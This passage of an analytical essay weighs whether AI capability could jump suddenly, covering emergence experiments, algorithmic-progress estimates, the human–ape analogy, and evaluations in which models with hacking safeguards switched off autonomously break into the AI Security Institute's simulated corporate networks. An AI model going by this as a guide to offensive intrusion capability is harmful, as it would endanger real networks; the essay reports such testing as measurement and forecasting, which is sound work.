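Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds at each network size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded grew with network size. The most common result therefore jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the average over all seeds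 rose much more smoothly.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so scoring alone did not create them. This counts against the simplest version of the skeptics' case, in which a finer measure always makes the jump disappear. But some of the smaller networks had already learned to add longer numbers, which counts against the idea that an ability becomes available only at the size where a published curve rises sharply. An abrupt change occurred at a much smaller size, when networks reached three layers and success first became possible.

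Zhao and colleagues also tried this with real language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter model 80 times, each time to different random values, and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. With 5% exam questions, almost every version failed. With 10%, the versions split into two groups, and the failing group scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. With more than 20%, every version did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times larger learned the format every time from the 10% mixture.

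In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked abilities during training instead of across model sizes. They studied Pythia, a set of language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. In those that learned it, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a different point for each seed. Larger models learned earlier on average.

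The change coincided with new patterns of *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier words. To continue a sequence, the model has to find where the current item appeared before and copy what came next. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from just after the jump and put them into the version of the model from just before it. Replacing as few as 16 of the model's attention components made most of the ability appear early, which is good evidence that the lack of these patterns had been holding the ability back.

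They also trained a one-layer network on an artificial problem with 16 separate outputs. Its total loss had long flat stretches broken by sharp drops, which came when the network learned individual parts of the problem. In a language model, a vast number of such drops at different moments could add up to the smooth curves that scaling laws describe, much as separate skills average out in Epoch's index. However, the experiments involved models thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, and simple abilities that all large models have.

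A company that trains only one very large model gets a single draw from the distribution of possible outcomes at that size. Suppose the share of training runs that learn some skill, when the runs differ only in random seed, rises from 30% to 60% between two generations. The company could easily see complete failure followed by complete success. But larger models also learn more reliably, so luck matters less for skills well within their reach and most for skills at the edge of what models of that size can learn.

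### Two recent steps

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests whether AI can complete paid freelance work. It includes 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The projects took human professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. An AI agent receives the original instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Work that falls just short gets no partial credit.

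In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, while two slightly older models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded on about 21%. The best score took most of a year and several generations of models to rise from 2.5% to about 21%, then almost doubled with one release.

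This rise looks less abrupt if we treat each project as a chain of steps. If every project had 50 steps, the three scores would correspond to success rates per step of 92.9%, 96.9% and 98.2%, and the last improvement would be smaller than the one before it. Real projects vary in length and difficulty, so these numbers show only that steady progress could produce such a rise. Mazeika and colleagues found some direct evidence of steady progress in 2025. They also asked judges which of two agents had come closer to completing each project, and by this finer measure newer models were improving steadily while nearly all their work still failed.

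The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports a steeper step. The institute, part of the British government, builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them unaided. Zero Energy is its hardest network, with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

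The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These caveats matter a great deal for judging the danger to real companies, but less for judging the size of the step between models, unless the error helped one model more than another.

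No model had an intermediate success rate on Zero Energy, but some did on an easier network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, that requires the success rate at each step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. Going from no successes to nearly all, as happened on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, requires a much larger improvement. That jump would be easier to explain if Sol lacked one or two essential skills that Astra had, but a count of successful runs can't show whether Sol failed at the first obstacle or the last.

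### Do the steps come together?

If many different tasks all depended on one missing skill, models that gained it would improve on all of them at about the same time, producing a general jump. MMLU gives a small example. Wei and colleagues found that models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average across the exam's subjects, which include mathematics, history and law. Models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. They are unlikely to have learned dozens of subjects at once. Zhao and colleagues connect the jump to the models' learning the multiple-choice format, which would have let them use knowledge they already had. This is an overhang of the kind Krakovna and colleagues describe, although here the missing skill mattered mainly for passing exams. Reasoning models are a more important example, since working through a problem at length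 helps with many tasks. Their arrival raised Epoch's general index by about nine months' worth of progress.

The two steps of late 2026 happened at different times. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run while still failing at about four in five freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.2 then did about twice as well on the projects, although it was only five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate. Progress was uneven even within hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That was the largest improvement on any of Irregular's three sets of tests, but it was far smaller than a jump from no successes to all of them.

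People also hear more about tests where scores jump than about tests where they rise gradually. With hundreds of tests in use, some will show a jump in any given year even if general ability rises smoothly, so a few striking examples are weak evidence of a general jump. Better evidence would be large jumps by the same model on many unrelated tests that researchers had chosen in advance. Epoch's index comes closest to such a check, and it has shown only modest jumps.

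The research on emergence therefore weakens the skeptics' argument from smooth loss, but it gives little support to the claim that a general jump is coming. Sudden gains in single abilities are common enough that a smooth loss curve doesn't show that another won't happen. A general jump would require a model to gain a skill whose absence was holding back many tasks at once, and the known examples of such skills have had fairly small effects. Researchers have no reliable way to find such a skill before a model learns it, so they can't rule out one with larger effects.

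A single ability can also be dangerous without a general jump in capability. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the AI Security Institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The institute's staff specialise in measuring this ability and had watched it improve rapidly since April, but they still misjudged how soon a model would succeed.

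## Does progress depend on many small improvements or on one key insight?

The skill whose absence holds back many tasks at once could be general intelligence. Many early writers on AI risk expected intelligence to have a core, a fairly compact way of learning and reasoning that works in almost any field. They thought AI would remain a collection of tools for single tasks until someone discovered this core, and that a single program could then master chemistry, programming and politics by the same method.

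A single key insight could cause a jump because a general method may be nearly useless until its last piece is found. The computers to run it would also already exist. If the method needed a thousandth of the computing power in a large data centre, its discoverer could run a thousand copies on the first day. Skeptics reply that deep learning has advanced through bigger computers and a long series of modest improvements, and that companies put each improvement to use as soon as it worked.

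### The aeroplane and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky compares the discovery to the first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb, because both had to cross a threshold before they worked. A machine with slightly too little lift stays on the ground. In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split others. If each split causes *k* more on average, and *k* is below 1, a single split leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) in total. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* is above 1, the number of splits grows exponentially until the material blows itself apart. Physicists could therefore raise *k* steadily and still have no bomb until it passed 1. The Nagasaki bomb weighed under five tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

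Christiano replies that a slightly worse version usually comes first and is nearly as useful. His argument is strongest where many people could profit from that version. The atomic bomb came from a secret wartime project that had no customers for a weaker bomb, whereas AI companies sell every intermediate model they can. Steven Byrnes, who expects a jump, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, simple ideas that people could have had many years earlier.

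To measure how often such breaks happen, AI Impacts examined nearly forty technological trends and expressed each sudden advance as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate. It found ten clear advances of more than a century, including nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The size of a break depended heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons produced about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram but no clear early progress in energy per dollar.

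If the average trend covered a century, ten large breaks in about 4,000 years of combined history would give any one trend roughly a 2–3% chance of a large break per decade, or about 15% if the smaller cases count too. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, so the true rates are probably lower. These rates also apply to single measures, such as the length of bridges, while a general jump in AI would have to show up in many measures at once. Large breaks happen often enough that nobody can rule one out in AI, but anyone who expects one needs a reason specific to AI.

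### What has worked so far

Pope's 2023 essay lists exotic alternatives to ordinary deep learning that researchers had already tried. Most had failed to beat training a standard network with more data and compute. This is evidence against a far better method that is easy to find, but only moderate evidence against one that is hard to find. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose such a method exists and each of 50 serious attempts had a 2% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 fail would be 36%. If no such method exists, all 50 are certain to fail, so their failure gives a Bayes factor of a little under 3 against its existence.

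Skeptics also argue that the design of the network seems to matter little. Almost all leading language models are *Transformers*, in which attention lets the network look back at any earlier word. Researchers have built several rivals, including Mamba and RWKV, that keep a running summary of the text instead. These perform about as well as Transformers but not much better, which suggests that most of the ability comes from data and compute. The opposing explanation is that all these designs share the limits of training a large network to predict text, which a different approach might avoid.

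Recent gains have required a lot of separate work on individual skills. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, each of which teaches a model a skill such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. This progress is gradual because each environment improves only part of what a model can do. But Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, takes the need for these environments as a sign that something is missing. People learn to use a browser without a purpose-built course, and he argues that training models skill by skill would make little sense if AI were close to learning as people do. This evidence supports gradual progress today but doesn't rule out a large insight later.

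### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a sixth each year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X in December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for a large part of the recent rise in capability, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

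These figures count against the claim that bigger computers did nearly all the work. They don't show how many ideas were involved, because ten improvements of 20% each combine to give about a sixfold gain, and one very good idea could give the same gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular innovations. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models, replaced newer components with older ones, and measured how much extra compute each replacement required. Most innovations had improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. Their benefits also overlapped, so the whole set together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate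 gains.

Most of the remaining progress came from two changes. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which replaced the *LSTM*, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the corrected balance 3.7-fold and everything else they included 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the two changes together for 88%. They conclude that progress looks "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

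This is the best quantitative evidence for key insights, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure applies to training runs many thousands of times larger. Ho's figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total, and that gap remains unexplained. The analysis also stops in 2023. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online critique, lists many techniques in newer Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach's team did not test, including better ways to divide work among specialised parts of a network.

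Better data may matter more than either kind of algorithm. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired training methods from various years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years, then tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest text to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest method to the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newer text came from much larger web scrapes and from filters that kept the most useful pages, which looks like steady engineering. However, Patel and Han caution that many of the better methods also made very large training runs possible.

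In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) similarly estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer, amount to less than a tenfold gain. As one of his checks, he uses nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that this saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

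| Estimate | What became more efficient | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Reaching a given ability on benchmarks | Recent models | about 6× |
| Ho and colleagues, earlier study | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, counting identified innovations | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
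| Byrnes | The core learning method after the Transformer | 2018–early 2026 | at most about 1.3× |

The estimates differ so much partly because they count different things. Those based on benchmark ability include gains from reinforcement learning and data, which the narrower measures leave out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some assumptions could move certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The measurements support the skeptics' view that a great deal of useful progress is incremental, but not the stronger claim that no single idea has mattered much.

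### Did the Transformer or reasoning training break the trend?

The Transformer is the strongest candidate for a key insight, but its benefits arrived gradually. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach the same loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolate to a gap of about 77 times for the training runs of 2017 and several hundred times for those of 2023. Companies therefore gained more from the same idea each time they built a bigger model. A smooth trend in efficiency could have come largely from one insight and steadily growing compute.

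Other estimates of the Transformer's advantage when it first appeared range from 20-fold to 60-fold. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 20-fold to 77-fold gain equals two to three years of that growth. AI Impacts counted a break only if it delivered at least ten years of progress, and the Transformer would fall well short. Three years of progress is still a big step in such a fast-moving field. But developers took five years to get from the first Transformer language models in 2018 to GPT-4, with several widely used models along the way.

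Training models to reason is the other candidate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several OpenAI models and showed that this training barely changed how well they predict text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, GPT-4o and its successors o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On Anthropic's capability index, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. Anyone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed most of the improvement.

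o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which was a fast rise because OpenAI released the two models less than a year apart. The frontier rose by less, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 130. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that reasoning improved models as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have, although reasoning models cost more to run. Compute growing 4.1-fold a year takes about 20 months to increase tenfold.

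The gain also reached different companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes by a pseudonymous writer, breaks Epoch's index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training, a year or more apart. Many people instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, a major insight roughly doubled each company's rate of progress, but neither pulled far ahead for long.

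Both insights broke the earlier trend by some measure. The Transformer made training many times more efficient, and reasoning models brought a small jump in capability followed by faster progress. Neither took AI from unimpressive to superhuman, and in both cases developers found a weak version first and spent years improving it. But two cases are a small sample, and they come from a period in which companies were mostly scaling up methods that already worked. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, sees 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and 2026 as the start of a new age of research. If he is right, large insights may become more common.

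### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Byrnes accepts that language models improve smoothly, but he thinks they are the wrong kind of system. In 2025 he argued that no amount of scaling, reinforcement learning or added tools would ever let them do everything people can do. His example was an AI that founds a company and builds it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He didn't defend this belief at length, and said the world would probably find out quite soon. Recent results count somewhat against him. When he wrote, AI agents failed at nearly all paid freelance projects, but Claude Fable 5.2 now succeeds at about two in five. Running a company alone for years is much harder, so his claim is still unresolved.

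Byrnes expects superhuman AI to come from an algorithm like the one in the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains roughly 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and Byrnes thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so the algorithm can't be enormously complicated. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple method that nobody has discovered yet.

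Byrnes expects a jump because a brain-like system would become impressive only when it was nearly finished. It would have to work things out for itself from the beginning, whereas language models gained useful abilities early by imitating human text. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes little more. The new method would also attract little attention or money until it could do something that language models could not, and by then language models would have set a very high standard.

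Byrnes guesses that the step from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. The *AI 2027* scenario, which also describes a fast takeoff, assumes millions. In calendar time he expects two years at most, and he thinks a single training run might cross both thresholds in the same week. AI that improves itself could shorten this further, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because once a program matched the best human minds, its developers could make it bigger, speed it up and run a million copies.

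He also expects the system to need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, even for training. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need at most 2 × 10²². A company able to train with 10²⁶ operations would have at least 5,000 times as much compute as it needed. At the recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, developers would take six years to increase their compute 5,000-fold, but the discovery would make that much extra compute useful at once.

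That is a very large overhang, and Byrnes thinks neuroscience has created another one. Researchers have published around 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He expects developers who understood the brain's basic method to find answers in those papers quickly whenever they got stuck. And because the system would need so little hardware, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build it, which would make it very hard for governments to control.

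Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, makes a related argument that does not depend on copying the brain. In her view, today's AI may already have most of the ingredients of general intelligence but still lack one or more essential ones. This resembles the fifty-step task with one missing skill, except that what is missing would matter for nearly everything. The argument shows how smooth progress could come before a jump, but not that current systems are in this position.

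Byrnes also cites his low estimate of algorithmic progress since the Transformer. If researchers get close to the best possible version of an approach soon after they find it, a new approach should mature quickly too. He says this is not terribly strong evidence, and his estimate leaves out data and several other improvements. He argues that better data would matter less for a system that doesn't learn by imitation.

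### Would a new paradigm arrive smoothly?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that a new paradigm could replace language models but doubts that it would arrive as Byrnes describes. He thinks researchers would probably discover a weak, inefficient version first. It might need a thousand times the compute of the human brain to match top experts overall, while already beating them at certain tasks. Companies with the biggest data centres would be first to make it useful. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

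Companies would also have a strong incentive to combine the new method with what they already have. They could train a brain-like system partly by imitation learning, in which it copies human behaviour, or attach it to a language model. The system would then start with much of what language models can do, and the new method would add to those abilities. Customers would see another improvement in a product they already used. Combining the methods could remove the long, unimpressive stage that Byrnes's jump depends on.

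Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. He notes that a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means instead of repeating it, and that a module that made her repeat it would probably hinder her understanding. Greenblatt answers that people do learn a great deal from others, and that language models get broad abilities from imitating huge numbers of examples. A new system would only have to benefit from human data somehow, even if it didn't use imitation the way the brain does. That seems likely given how much data there is and how much companies would gain from using it.

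The history of Go gives both Byrnes and Greenblatt some support. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, one version of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that also learned without human games, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. Its total training compute grew less than threefold in that time, and this is the kind of rapid climb Byrnes has in mind. But Greenblatt points out that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and that earlier ones got quite far with human games and rules of thumb. He adds that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, because the final version of AlphaGo Zero was bigger and trained for much longer. He also notes that if language models correspond to the older Go programs, they should take over a good deal of human work before the new paradigm arrives,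 which is very different from what Byrnes expects.

Another reply is that evolution builds brains through small changes that each have to be useful or at least harmless, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that help on their own. Engineers could then benefit from each part as they found it. However, engineers who copy a finished design may not find the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place, even though inventors had developed it through a long series of cruder engines.

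Byrnes argues that a smooth takeoff requires some obstacle that lets the new system do valuable work but keeps it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. If the first useful version uses a thousand times as much compute as the brain, closing that gap takes many separate improvements, and meanwhile the supply of chips limits how far companies can compensate with more hardware.

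The evidence from language models favours Greenblatt, though not decisively. The Transformer became far more valuable as developers gave it more compute, and reasoning training improved over several generations of models. If the next insight is similar, its first versions will be imperfect and need a lot of compute. Byrnes's system would be an exception because it would work well with very little compute from early on. Nobody has yet built a learning system that does that across many fields. The human brain shows that such a system is possible, but not that the first artificial version would be anywhere near as efficient.

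## Does the human leap over other apes predict a similar leap in AI?

Byrnes uses the human brain as proof that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists. An older argument starts from that brain's evolution. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and their brains still have the same basic plan, though a human brain has about three times as many neurons. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees make simple tools from sticks and stones. If such a small biological difference produced such a huge gain in ability, a small change to an AI system might do the same.

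In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so it can't have given humans a separate adaptation for metallurgy, nuclear physics and every other subject that chimpanzees can't learn. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear reactors. He concluded that a small change to some mind designs makes their abilities spread to many fields at once. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

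The comparison raises concern about a sudden jump in AI if brain size is like computing power, because developers can triple their training compute in about nine months at recent growth rates. But they have tripled it many times since 2018, and no single tripling has produced a gap between models like the one between humans and chimpanzees. In the Chinchilla formula, a tripling removes about 15% of the loss that scaling can remove. If the human leap has a parallel in AI, it probably comes from something other than size.

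### What evolution selected for

In his 2018 post, Christiano answered that natural selection had not been favouring technology, science or culture in the ancestors of chimpanzees. Selection doesn't favour traits for their distant benefits, and the abilities that would eventually let a species take over the world made little difference to how many offspring an individual ape had. Human intelligence is also most valuable to groups, whereas selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made apes much better at learning from one another but didn't evolve for millions of years. Once selection began to favour such abilities, they could improve quickly.

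On this account, the quantity that a process optimises rises continuously, while other quantities can leap. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so it should rise continuously. An AI at the "chimpanzee" stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have spent years making it useful. Language models have fitted this description fairly well, since companies found paying uses for them long before they could do a whole job.

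Yudkowsky agrees that neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be general, so generality should rise along a somewhat different curve when people aim for it. But he objects that Christiano only gives a reason why AI might develop differently, then treats smooth progress as the default. He thinks the human case still shows that very general designs can be close to much less general ones, whatever evolution was selecting for.

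The human example is weak evidence about how easily a search finds the design for a general mind, because people can ask the question only on a planet where evolution produced them. Even if the design was extraordinarily hard to find, everyone who looked back would see that evolution had found it. The example is better evidence about how close that design was to an ape's brain, since observers would also have emerged from a slower history in which a series of species each built slightly better towns.

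In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo reduced Christiano's reply to two questions. Would simple changes have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? And will humans continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs? He put the chance of a "yes" at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. If Christiano needs both answers to be yes, and they are independent, his reply has a 15% chance of being right, though Ngo didn't combine the estimates himself. He called his numbers very rough, and the exercise moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

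His first question depends on why other animals have so little culture. Ngo considered three explanations and estimated the chance that each is the most important:

- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species until its general and social skills are close to human (40%).
- They would be useful earlier, but natural selection does not directly favour them (45%).
- They are too complex for a species with weaker general and social skills to acquire (15%).

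Only the second fits Christiano's reply well. The first draws on Lewis and Laland's research on copying. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes, on average, on the 10th attempt. At 95%, it comes on the 20th. A small gain in intelligence could therefore make culture much more valuable, and AI might benefit just as sharply from a small gain even if its developers had always aimed for usefulness.

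Ngo also has doubts about the second explanation. Chimpanzees help one another even when doing so somewhat disadvantages the helper, and such behaviour may have begun among relatives and spread. If early forms of culture were even more valuable, it is odd that they did not spread in the same way. He still gives this explanation the highest probability, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills would work.

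AI researchers overlook simple ideas too. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that no one unfamiliar with cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. He adds that a late discovery could bring a bigger jump if ideas become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew with compute, which is consistent with that possibility. If researchers take another ten years to find an idea like that, they will have far more compute to use with it.

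However, Ngo's second question sets a very high standard, because progress can stay smooth even if developers miss many simple changes, as long as none of them is holding back nearly everything. Ngo himself gives a reason to expect smooth progress. People can do the parts of a job that an AI can't, so a flawed AI can still be valuable, whereas a wild animal with one serious weakness tends to die. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy considerably, but it depends on developers not having a blind spot of their own.

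### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023) rejects the analogy altogether in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He proposes a specific cause for the human leap and argues that AI development has nothing like it. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy.

Pope starts from the difference in speed between evolution and learning. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Natural selection then slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. He thinks each brain update is probably also more effective than an evolutionary one.

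Humans found a way to keep some of this learning. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns passes into lasting culture:

$$\frac{1.2 \text{ billion}}{10{,}000} = 120{,}000$$

Culture then advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, individual brains improved gradually over millions of years, with no sudden jump, and had little effect on the world because what they learned kept being lost. Progress sped up enormously once culture preserved some of that learning.

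The arithmetic is only illustrative. It treats one update in a brain and one generation of selection as comparable amounts of progress, and nobody has measured how much of what people learn is passed on through culture. If only one part in a billion were passed on, culture's advantage over evolution would nearly vanish. History provides better support. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years with roughly the same brains, so most of the gain must have come from accumulated knowledge.

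Psychologists' comparisons of apes and young children fit this explanation. Chimpanzees do about as well as small children on tests of memory and simple physical problems, but much worse at learning from others. Language models are trained on text that contains centuries of human knowledge, so they start with the culture that chimpanzees lack. They have become better at using it over many generations.

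Pope then asks whether AI training wastes anything comparable. A developer who copied evolution would train millions of tiny networks from scratch for a billion steps each, use the results to make one small change to the design, and delete all the networks. Researchers have tried milder versions, such as automated searches through many designs, but the best known way to use a given amount of compute is to train one big model. Pope doubts that all the smaller runs OpenAI used to tune GPT-4 together took as much compute as the final run. He also cites a method for training a network to learn new tasks quickly, which used 10 to 40 times as much compute on the inner learning of each task as on the outer training across tasks. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner learning.

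Developers waste some compute by training each new model from scratch. But if each generation uses ten times as much compute as the one before, all earlier generations together use only about 11% as much as the newest. Reusing all of it would hardly change the rate of progress.

The training of reasoning models, which came after Pope's essay, is a little closer to evolution. A model might write 100,000 tokens of working and receive a single reward for the final answer. But training uses that working to adjust the model, and the next attempt starts from the improved model. Much less learning is therefore lost than when an animal dies.

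Pope concludes that forecasters should not use evolution as even weak evidence for a jump, or as an illustration of one. He compares evolution to a carmaker run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from this. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, through AI doing AI research or gathering its own training data, but he considers both mechanisms different from the one behind the human leap.

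### What other animals pass on

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes Pope's biology. Animals pass on more than genes. Parents transmit hormones and microbes, beavers leave dams, and the young of many species learn by imitation. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys already have a great capacity for copying. If so, it would be strange for the huge gain Pope describes to have gone unused for so long.

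Pope replies that these channels already carry as much as they can, so they give every generation a fixed advantage that doesn't accumulate. A young chimpanzee that learns from its mother how to crack nuts ends up roughly as good at it as she was.

A full channel can turn into an expanding one, as a example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each generation loses 10% of the techniques it inherits and invents 10 new ones. The stock settles at 100 techniques, where losses balance inventions. Reducing the loss to 5% doubles the stock to 200, where it levels off again. Now suppose inventions build on existing knowledge, so that each generation adds new techniques equal to 8% of the stock it inherits. With a 10% loss, the stock shrinks by 2% a generation. With a 5% loss, it grows by 3% a generation and is 19 times as large after 100 generations. The modest improvement in copying turns decline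 into exponential growth, much as a chain reaction takes off when *k* passes 1.

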